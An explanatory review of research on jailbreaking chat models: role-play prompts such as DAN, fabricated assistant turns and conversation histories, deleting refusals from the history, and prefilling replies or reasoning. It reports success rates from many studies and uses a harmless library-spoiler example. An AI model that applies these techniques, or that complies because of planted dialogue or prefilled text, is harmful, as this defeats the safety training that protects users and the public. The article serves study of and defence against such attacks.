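# Fabricated dialogue, prompt length and repeated sampling as jailbreaks of chat models

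## How does a chat model read a conversation, and what is a jailbreak?

A chat model is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer messages in a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Developers also give these models safety training, which teaches them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and answer the rest. Safety training is done by fine-tuning, which means extra training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

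Most research on jailbreaks uses dangerous requests, but a harmless case works the same way. Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant that the developer has trained never to reveal how novels end. The assistant will find a book, renew a loan or describe the opening chapters of a detective story, but it declines to say who the murderer is. The model could answer, because it learned language from text that included many plot summaries, and safety training did not erase them. The training only made a refusal the likely reply to such questions. A reader who gets the assistant to name the murderer anyway has jailbroken it.

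### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages from two parties, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them, explains how the messages become that sequence. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that continues whatever text it gets. Developers then fine-tune the base model on text laid out as conversations, and the resulting chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens.

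The chat template takes a list of messages, each with a role, and joins them, usually with special tokens that mark where a message begins and which role it belongs to. A system message holds directions for how the model should behave, user messages come from the person, and assistant messages come from the model. After the last user message, the template usually adds a marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Each model learns a particular set of markers in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models that have the same base model but use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse.

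So when a reader asks the library assistant a third question, the model receives a single text containing the library's instructions, the two earlier questions and replies, and the new question. It has no separate record of what it wrote before. A passage counts as the assistant's because a marker labels it that way.

For the next position in the sequence, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same request can bring different replies. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, the probability of drawing it is

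p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely one. Suppose the first token of the library assistant's reply determines whether it refuses or answers, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.9 for a refusal and 0.1 for an answer. The probability of an answer falls to about 0.012 at temperature 0.5 and to zero at temperature 0. Users do not always control this setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature that a client sends.

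### Who keeps the history

The model retains nothing between replies, so someone has to send it the earlier conversation every time. On a chat site, the operator does this, and the user types only the newest message. Stream's *Implementing Context-Aware AI Responses in Your Chat App*, a guide from a software vendor, describes Claude's website as storing the whole conversation and sending it with each new request.

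Programmers reach the same models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and they have more control over the conversation there. Anthropic's API is stateless by default, meaning that the server doesn't store the conversation and the client sends the full history with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that clients can write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of sending back Claude's replies. OpenAI supports this too. It also offers an option in which its server stores the conversation and the client sends only new input. Anthropic has a version of this option in beta.

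Some models write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this reasoning carries a cryptographic signature, so the API returns an error if a client alters it in the conversation history. The API does not check the ordinary text of a reply in this way.

The library's assistant therefore has two kinds of user. A reader at the website can write only the user's messages. A programmer with access to a stateless API can send a whole conversation history, including replies the assistant never gave, such as ones that reveal the endings of four novels. A made-up reply that the model receives as its own is a fabricated assistant turn. The reader at the website could also type out an imaginary dialogue, but the template would label all of it as the user's.

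A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any reasoning tokens towards this limit. When a conversation exceeds it, some text must be left out, and chat sites may drop the oldest text first.

### What a success rate counts

Researchers report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. Studies can use this term for quite different quantities.

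One reason is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of that year, in about thirty different ways. They sorted the results by hand into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, where the model had misunderstood the request or strayed from it. The unclear cases can outnumber the rest. With ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, Claude v1.3 gave an on-topic response to 3% of requests, refused 6% and gave an unclear response to the other 91%. A judge who counted everything except a refusal as a success would have reported 94% instead of 3%.

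Wei and colleagues also did not grade replies for accuracy. Under their scheme, a library assistant that confidently names the wrong murderer counts as jailbroken, though a stricter judge who checked the answer against the novel would not count it.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The best single method in that study succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3. Both figures rise to 100% if a request counts as broken when any of 28 methods works. Repeating one method raises the same problem. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sent every combination of prompt and question to two OpenAI models five times at temperature 1, for a total of 31,200 queries, and judged the replies by hand. Five replies to one question can be scored by the share that succeeded, or as a success if any of them did, and the second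 score is never lower than the first.

A jailbreak's success rate also needs to be compared with the rate without an attack. When the 32 requests were sent on their own, GPT-4 gave an on-topic response 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did, so the high figures above do reflect the attacks. But a high rate can also occur because a model has little safety behaviour to break. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found a mean success rate of about 86% for Dolly, an openly released model, with no jailbreak prompt.

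### From primed dialogue to DAN

Planting dialogue in a prompt seems to be older than the chat format. In *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster recalled that before ChatML, an early format with role markers, it was easy to get any model to make horrible statements by priming it with a dialogue that implicitly supported them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits how base models work. A base model continues text, and if one speaker in a transcript answers everything, the natural continuation is another answer.

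Role-play jailbreaks drew public attention soon after ChatGPT's release. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* reported that users had been getting prohibited replies from ChatGPT since December 2022 by giving it a character to play. The best-known character was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), supposedly another AI that was exempt from OpenAI's rules. As OpenAI blocked versions of the prompt, users rewrote it. In DAN 5.0, which appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023, the character lost points for each refusal and would cease to exist at zero. DAN 6.0 followed three days later. When Vice tried the role, ChatGPT accepted it but still refused the requests.

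Most early jailbreaks belonged to this family. Of 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues had collected by late April 2023, 97% relied on some kind of pretence. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them reached success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had stayed online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's countermeasures pushed about 71% of the prompts Shen and colleagues tested below a 10% success rate on the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023. But rewording a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 48% to 86%. All of these figures describe 2023 models and are now out of date.

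The prompts in that collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary ones. Models at the time could not take prompts as long as today's. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the context window at the start of 2023 at around 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay, or about seven such prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of the company's most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for nearly 1,900. The larger windows made room for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with dozens to hundreds of fabricated exchanges in which the model complies.

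### Two explanations

Why should a character sketch or a cipher undo safety training? Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons, which later researchers still use.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Suppose a reader asks the library assistant to begin its reply with cheerful agreement and then say who the murderer is. The model writes the cheerful opening because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then unlikely to follow, because such openings rarely lead to refusals in the pre-training data. On GPT-4 this approach succeeded on seven of the 32 requests (22%), but on only two (6%) when the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", so the content of the opening mattered. These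 numbers are small, and neither version worked on Claude v1.3. A related method, which asked for a reply without the usual phrases of refusal, succeeded on 25% of requests on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude v1.3, and on none on either model when the researchers reversed the rules. DAN's dense instructions for playing a part and its requirement that replies open with the character's name fit the same explanation.

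The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. The library's developer presumably used questions in plain English for the assistant's safety training. If a reader puts the question in a code that the model picked up in pre-training, the model may understand it and answer, because nothing in its safety training resembled that input. GPT-4 answered 34% of requests written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. The attack depends on the model being able to read the code. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded text and gave unclear replies 91% of the time.

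Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve either problem. The training objective behind OpenAI's chat models of the time rewarded replies that people preferred, but it also penalised drifting too far from the original model and included a term for predicting pre-training text, so safety competed with other aims from the start. Safety training also has to cover each new ability a model gains. Patching known attacks helped only against those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless question presented in the same role-play format. Each of the 32 requests still succeeded with some other method.

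The researchers had only indirect support for the two explanations because they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. The explanations are also so broad that one can fit almost any successful jailbreak under one or the other afterwards, so the controlled comparisons, such as the changed opening, are stronger evidence than the classification. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the two as a prominent hypothesis and describes the causes of these failures as still insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. This is a reasonable extension of the 2023 result, in which the strongest attacks were also combinations.

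Wei and colleagues let their attacker reword the request but not change the system message or the message history. Their main runs used temperature 0, so asking again would have produced much the same reply. Many users can also change what the history says, including what the model supposedly said earlier, and how long it is, up to a million tokens. They can also choose how many replies to draw to the same request.

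## Why does a fabricated assistant turn make a model more likely to comply?

Suppose a programmer fabricates a turn in which the library assistant discusses a detective story and offers to name the murderer, then sends the user message "Yes, please". The assistant may give the name, although it would have refused a direct question. A reader at the website can try something similar by typing the same exchange into the message box.

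When a fabricated turn is sent through an API, the model receives the same tokens as if it had written the reply itself, so nothing in the input records who wrote it. At most, the text may differ from the model's usual replies.

In the website case, the user label on the typed dialogue is a clue to its origin. But a model does not read role markers as strictly as a computer program would. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models infer who is speaking from the meaning and layout of the text, so text that merely looks like a change of speaker can pass for one. If a service also let users type the template's special tokens, even the clue would disappear. OpenAI's API returned an error when a message contained these tokens.

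### The Context Compliance Attack

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, studied the API case. In their Context Compliance Attack, the false reply touches on a sensitive topic, states that the assistant is ready to go further, and asks a yes-or-no question that offers the restricted material. The request that the model was trained to refuse for safety then appears in what looks like the assistant's own words, and the user's last message only has to agree, so it contains nothing objectionable.

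Russinovich and Salem tried 11 tasks on 18 models, with five independent trials of each task. They counted a task as a success if any trial produced the restricted content, and they checked the outputs by hand. Sixteen models carried out at least some of the tasks. Two of Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 models carried out all 11. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o1, carried out eight and six. The two models from Meta's older Llama 2 family carried out none, and Russinovich and Salem do not explain why.

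Success in any of five trials is a lenient criterion. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)^5

An attack that works 13% of the time has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials, and one that works 37% of the time has a 90% chance. When a task is marked as a success, the attack might therefore work on it nearly every time or only about one time in eight. Russinovich and Salem report that most tasks succeeded on the first trial, which suggests that the rates were often high, but they give no counts. A failure on a single task is also weak evidence, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 5% of cases. The Llama 2 result is stronger evidence because none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

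The study also didn't give the models the same tasks without the false turn as a control, and some models might have completed the milder tasks on request. These include an expletive-filled rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another in a fight, as worded in Microsoft's blog post about the same research, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*. The study shows that people could get restricted content from most of these models with a very simple false history, but not how often the attack works or how much the false turn contributes.

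### False history typed by the user

According to Microsoft, systems that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are not susceptible to the Context Compliance Attack. Users of these systems can still type a false history into a message, and Wei, Zhao and colleagues tested this case. Their success rates are out of date because they used models from 2023 and 2024, but they also tested directly whether a model treats planted text as its own earlier reply.

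They began with a genuine exchange, then sent a user message that contained a different, invented exchange and asked the model to repeat its last reply. They scored an answer a against a message m by the share of the message's tokens that reappeared in the answer:

S(a, m) = |tokens(a) ∩ tokens(m)| / |tokens(m)|

The injection counted as successful if the score was above 0.5 for the invented reply and below 0.5 for the genuine one. An automated search, which needed no knowledge of the model's real template, found dialogue formats that worked in 98% of trials on GPT-3.5, 92% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 82% on InternLM, the most resistant model. These figures exclude dialogues on which a model failed even when the researchers used its real template. In the library's case, a reader could type an exchange in which the assistant gives away an ending, and the assistant would then repeat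 that reply as its own.

A model can accept a false history and still refuse a harmful request. The study's headline success rates are 98% on GPT-3.5 and 86% on Llama 3, but the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "sorry", as a success. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, the rates fell by less than six percentage points on average and by 15 at most. A larger problem is that the attacks behind these rates also disguised the sensitive words in the request. On Llama 3, the disguise alone succeeded 84% of the time. With planted agreement added, the rate was 86% in one experiment and 96% in another.

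Without the disguise, the results varied by model. The researchers started with an attack that simply ordered the model to ignore its instructions, then added false replies in which the assistant agreed to help. The success rate rose from 2% to 66% on Vicuna, an open model derived from Llama 2, and from 1% to 83% on InternLM. It stayed at 1% on Llama 3 and at zero on Llama 2. The false agreement got past weak safety training, but models with stronger training still refused.

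### Histories with more in them

More recent attacks fabricate more than the assistant's agreement to help. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack that insert a false history, either through an API or inside a user's message. In DIA-I, the false assistant turn contains only the beginning of a compliant answer, and the user asks for the rest. This imitates a prefill, which is text supplied as the opening of the model's current reply. DIA-II gives the model a word-substitution exercise that turns a harmless question into the harmful one, which the model then answers. Both kinds also include a replacement system message, false exchanges in which the assistant declares that it never refuses, and a poor answer that the user asks it to improve.

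The paper's headline success rates are 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o, for harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set. The attacker had ten queries and reworded the request after each failure. Results with a single query varied much more. DIA-I succeeded on 91% of requests with Google's Gemma 2 9B, 57% with Llama 3 8B and none with Llama 3.1 8B. DIA-II succeeded on 29%, 60% and 65%, in the same order. The measured rate also depended on the judge. DIA-II's rate on GPT-4o was 53% with one safety classifier and 74% with a later version of it.

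In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the parts of a false history. They used an unrestricted model to reword a harmful request so that it seemed more legitimate and to write a mildly harmful reply to it. They then presented this exchange to the target as its own history, followed by a question asking for more detail or other methods. In the library, the false reply might list the suspects and their motives, and the follow-up might ask which of them the last chapter confirms.

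They tested eight models on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the reply the highest of five harmfulness scores. With up to three false dialogues for each request, the attack succeeded 94.8% of the time when the planted reply was complete and 89.1% when it was only an outline. To analyze the attack more closely, they limited it to one dialogue per request and varied the dialogue's parts.

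| What the model received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, full false reply and follow-up, as separate turns | 78.7% |
| The same text in one user message, with role labels | 74.6% |
| The same text in one user message, without role labels | 74.8% |
| Original request, with a false reply and follow-up based on it | 57.2% |
| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Full false reply replaced by a bare statement of agreement | 40.5% |

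The reworded request succeeded nearly half the time without any false history, and adding the false reply and its follow-up raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points. The effect of the rewording depended on the model. When the original request replaced the reworded one, the success rate fell from 78.5% to 20% on GPT-4.1, but only from 82% to 79% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues created false histories using another model, Qwen1.5-72B, which they had found easy to jailbreak. They led it through a four-step conversation that became gradually more harmful. They then gave that conversation to the target model as its own history and asked for a more detailed example.

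The attack succeeded on 81% to 98% of AdvBench requests across seven models, and on 78% to 94% of JailbreakBench requests. The same requests sent directly succeeded at most 2% of the time. Hao and colleagues used a strict criterion, counting a reply as harmful only if two automated classifiers and at least three of five human reviewers labeled it harmful. But they tried up to six fabricated histories for each request, moving to another when one failed. Their closing message also forbade the model to refuse, and they did not test that message without the history, so the difference between direct requests and the full attack overstates what the history contributed.

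### The same request with and without a history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) wrote 1,500 five-message conversations that began with innocuous questions and ended with a harmful request. They gave seven models each harmful request once at the end of its conversation and once alone, a comparison missing from the Context Compliance study. An AI judge classified the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 98% of a checked sample.

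| Model | Illegal activities, without history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, without history | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
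| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the history raised the success rate on every OpenAI model, by 2.6 to 32.8 percentage points. It made almost no difference on Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused nearly everything. For offensive content, the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. The drop on GPT-5 Mini is too large to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The figures for offensive content need caution because the judge was told to count a reply as a success even if it only had the format of an article.

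The assistant turns in these conversations were the model's own replies, so the study measures the effect of a real history rather than a fabricated one. Those replies mostly answered harmless questions about definitions, penalties and past cases. The models had not yet done anything they were supposed to refuse, but the conversations still made some of them much more likely to comply. A fabricated history can presumably exploit the same tendency. The GPT-5 models, from August 2025, are the newest in any of the studies in this section, so these results may not apply to models from late 2026.

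### Consistency and its rivals

Hao and colleagues give the most explicit explanation of why false histories work. They argue that models tend to keep a conversation coherent, and that refusing a request after apparently answering similar ones would be inconsistent. They describe the target as misled into thinking it wrote the harmful replies, but the explanation doesn't require the model to have that belief. In ordinary text, someone who has just offered to do something usually does it, so a model trained on that text gives a refusal a low probability at that point.

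Two other explanations fit the same basic result. A model may simply imitate a pattern, so that a full answer to one question makes a full answer to the next more likely, no matter who gave the first. The other explanation is the mismatched generalisation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. If safety training mostly consists of harmful user requests followed by refusals, it may not carry over to conversations in which the harmful material appears in the assistant's turn. Meng and colleagues cite earlier researchers who observed that models are more likely to go along with harmful instructions in the assistant's text than in the user's, and who attributed this to the same imbalance in the training data.

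Miao and colleagues found that removing the assistant's label from the false reply made little difference on average. When they moved the whole dialogue into one user message and removed the role labels, the average success rate fell by only four points. It fell by 13 points on Llama 3 8B, but GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, complied slightly more often. If models comply to stay consistent with their own past conduct, the label should matter more than this. However, the models might still have recognised the passage as a reply from its content, so the result does not rule out some effect of apparent authorship.

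Wei, Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect on older models. They compared their injected history with a role-play prompt that contained the same messages but openly asked the model to continue a conversation the user had supplied. The injected version did better on three of four models, by 15 to 52 points, and worse on InternLM. In a separate test, they planted two replies that agreed with stereotypes about social groups. With the role labels in place, the models went on to agree with other stereotypes they normally rejected. When the researchers replaced the labels with spaces, the effect was notable on only one model. The false replies in the role-play comparison did little more than agree, so the apparent speaker may have mattered more there than in the Response Attack, where the false reply had real content. This study's models were also weaker and its judge cruder, so the newer result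 deserves more weight.

Two experiments suggest that a promise to help is not generally effective, although consistency also predicts that it should be, because a refusal would break the promise. In the Response Attack, replacing the full reply with a statement of agreement gave a success rate of 40.5%, lower than the 48.5% for the reworded request with no false reply. Meng and colleagues tested both of their attacks on three models after removing the exchanges in which the assistant declared that it would never refuse. DIA-I's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 57% to 37%, but in the other five cases the rate changed by no more than about two points. Promises seem to help in some combinations of attack and model, but they can't account for the general effect.

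More openly harmful histories worked less well in two studies, which is hard to explain by pattern imitation, because a model that copied whatever conduct it saw should comply more after a more harmful history. Hao and colleagues replaced their gradual conversations with histories from two other jailbreak methods, which they describe as obviously harmful. Success rates on AdvBench fell from between 81% and 98% to between 18% and 22% with one method, and to between 30% and 64% with the other. These histories may also have differed in other ways. Miao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which both versions left out the user's opening question. The attack succeeded 75.6% of the time when the false reply and follow-up came from the reworded request, and 60.6% when they came from the original one. An automated moderation tool rated the replies to the original requests as more toxic.

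Mismatched generalisation explains these findings more easily. A safety-trained model would still refuse when the harm is obvious, even in words attributed to the assistant, but it might comply when a mild fabricated reply is followed by a routine request for more detail. Mismatched generalisation would also explain why DIA-I's success rate fell from 57% on Llama 3 8B to zero on Llama 3.1 8B, if Meta trained the newer model on similar attacks, as Meng and colleagues suspect. They have no direct evidence for this, because developers rarely publish their safety-training data. The explanation's breadth is a weakness here too.

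Most plausibly, the content of the false reply matters more than its supposed author. The reply establishes the subject, so the next request can be short and harmlessly worded, and it makes a detailed answer the natural continuation. Safety training seems to cover this situation less well than a blunt request. A tendency to stay consistent with its apparent earlier replies may also make a model more likely to comply, particularly if the model is older or more weakly trained.

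### Refusals left in the history

If compliant replies in the history make a model more likely to comply, refusals should make it more likely to refuse again. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* that refusals do have this effect, as do safety warnings inside otherwise helpful replies. They support this with examples in which a model gave such a warning and then refused the next question.

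Their attack therefore edits the conversation history. When the target keeps refusing a question, the attacking program deletes the exchange and moves on to the next question. When the target answers with a warning, another model rewrites the answer without the warning. A false history can therefore consist almost entirely of things the target really wrote. For example, if the library assistant discusses a novel's suspects and then adds that it never reveals endings, a programmer could send back the same reply without the last sentence.

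The attack had an average success rate of 82% on HarmBench across six models, against 66% for the best other method compared. It reached 95% on GPT-4o but only 39.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures do not isolate the effect of removing refusals, because the attack also replans all its remaining questions after each answer. The example conversations do not isolate it either, since a model may refuse two questions in a row simply because both are harmful, whatever the history contains.

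Even a clean measurement would not show which explanation is right, because all three suggest that one refusal makes another more likely. A model that keeps to its past conduct should go on refusing, and so should one that imitates the pattern in the conversation. A conversation with a refusal in it may also look more like the examples from safety training. If the assistant on the library's website has just declined to name the murderer, a reader probably has a better chance in a new conversation than by asking again in the same one. A programmer who controls the history can delete the refusal instead.

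## What changes when the fabricated text opens the model's own reply?

After a fabricated earlier turn, the template closes that turn, adds the user's next message and opens a new assistant message before the model starts writing, so the library assistant can still begin its reply with a refusal. With a prefill, the programmer writes the first words of that reply and the model continues from them. If a reader asks who the murderer is and the prefill is "In the last chapter, the murderer turns out to be", the most natural next word is a name.

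Suppose again that the first token of the assistant's reply determines whether it refuses, and that a refusal has a probability of 0.9. With a prefill, the software never draws that token. Normally the first token y_1 comes from the distribution P(y_1 | x), where x is the conversation so far. After a prefill of k tokens, written ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, the first token that the model supplies comes from

P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

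The model can still refuse, but only by breaking off an answer that it has apparently begun.

Developers have ordinary reasons to want this feature. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, gives two examples in a 2026 article about its misuse. A prefill of an opening bracket leads the model to write JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and a prefill that announces a translation leads it to skip introductory remarks. A library could use a prefill to get a book's author and year in a form its catalogue accepts.

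Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses "prefill" more broadly, to cover both a complete false turn (a "full-turn prefill") and an unfinished one (a "partial-turn prefill"). It describes the partial kind as the more powerful technique.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a few supplied words matter so much because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. They worked with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models, which are now old, and used 330 harmful instructions from a test set called HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as the judge.

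Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology, and Gemma's began 96.7% with the same three words. To test how much such openings reduce harmful replies, the researchers prefilled refusals into the replies of the base models, which had no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began with an apology and the words "but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Shorter refusals reduced the rates less, but none of the resulting rates exceeded 16.4%. A base model has been trained on enough text to continue a refusal properly once one has started, so a developer can make the model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

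The researchers then measured whether training had in fact taken this shortcut. They collected harmful answers to the same instructions from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and fed them, token by token, to each chat model and its base model. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

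Here x is the instruction, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models make the same predictions. Suppose the library's chat model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and its base model 5%. If we count only those two outcomes, the divergence at the first token is about 2.4. If both models have a 1% chance of breaking off ten words into an answer, the divergence there is zero.

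Both Llama 2 and Gemma chat models diverged from their base models much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. As expected from this, the attack success rate against the chat models rose from near zero to over 50% in the prefill test as the researchers supplied more tokens of the harmful answers.

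Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example replies for fine-tuning put the refusal at the start, since nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. A later stage of training rewards or penalises replies the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a reply with a harmful beginning, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

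This is a more specific version of mismatched generalisation. It also helps explain why Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had some success in 2023 when they asked GPT-4 to open with cheerful agreement. Their attack depended on the model following that instruction, whereas a prefill writes the agreement directly into the reply.

A model still seems to carry information about harm deep into a reply, but that information has little influence on the next word. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of a reply and examined the model's internal state at that point. A simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless replies using that state, and the separation became clearer as the reply went on. The state at the last token of ordinary text gave a much weaker signal.

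### Open-weight models in 2026

The largest test of prefill so far used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six providers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their main test set contained 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

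The researchers tried 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request. Another model, already modified not to refuse, wrote most of the prefills. A reply counted as harmful only if two automated judges, neither of which saw the prefill, both rated it as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. This is stricter than most of the scoring in the studies of false history. But a kind of prefill counted as successful on a request if any of its five variants succeeded, which is lenient in the same way as the five trials in the Context Compliance study.

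The best strategy for each model had success rates ranging from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS and the ordinary version of Qwen3-Next, except on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where the rate was about 32%. Counting a request as broken if any of the 23 strategies worked brought the rate close to 100% for nearly every model and to 75% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Size made little difference within a model family. The one clear exception was a Qwen3 reasoning family in which the larger models were more vulnerable.

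Part of this success comes from repeated attempts. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests, so a prefill could add at most 17 percentage points for that model. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more of the requests sent without a prefill, so most of their failures under attack are due to the prefill.

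Success also depended on what the prefill contained. On average across six recent models, a generic statement of willingness succeeded on 19.6% of requests, one that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the best strategy, which imitated a message from the system, on 73.7%. Scrambled or broken-up text did badly. As in the Response Attack, real content worked better than a bare promise to help. The low figure for generic statements suggests that newer models resist the simplest prefills fairly well. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), whose results Do summarises, had reached 77% on the older Llama 3.1 8B with a short phrase of agreement, although their test and scoring were different.

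### Prefilling the reasoning

An attacker can put a prefill in the reasoning or the final answer of a model that reasons before it answers. Struppek and colleagues mainly used the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, a successful attack usually produced harmful material in the reasoning, while the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted such cases as successes because the harmful material was typically well organised and someone who runs the model can read all of it. On a website that hides the reasoning, many of these attacks would yield nothing.

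GPT-OSS behaved differently. When its reasoning was prefilled, the larger version mostly explained why it could not help and then refused. The researchers bypassed these refusals by leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer. For two of the models, they also wrote prefills that imitated the model's usual assessment of a request but reached the wrong verdict.

| Model | Prefill | Success rate |
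|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Any general strategy, in the reasoning | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Any general strategy, with the reasoning left empty | at least 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | One strategy tailored to the model | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Best general strategy | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Any general strategy | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | One strategy tailored to the model | 54.8% |
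| Qwen3-Next Thinking | The tailored strategy, with the reasoning cut short | 83.8% |

Reasoning therefore gave some protection, but mostly against attackers who used general prefills and left the reasoning in place. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. GPT-OSS 120B normally solves 96.2% of problems in a mathematics test, but when the reasoning was empty its score fell by 10 to 54 points with most prefills and by only 4.8 points with the tailored one. This loss may not matter much for requests that mainly need factual knowledge, which made up most of the harmful requests tested. Struppek and colleagues did not try highly technical requests or check whether the harmful answers were correct.

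### Trend Micro's test

Do's own test also covered models that only their developers can run. He reports testing 11 models, though his results list ten, and some of these ran on Trend Micro's servers. He made 420 attempts on each model, combining 14 kinds of false opening with requests for malicious code or for the confidential instructions in the system message.

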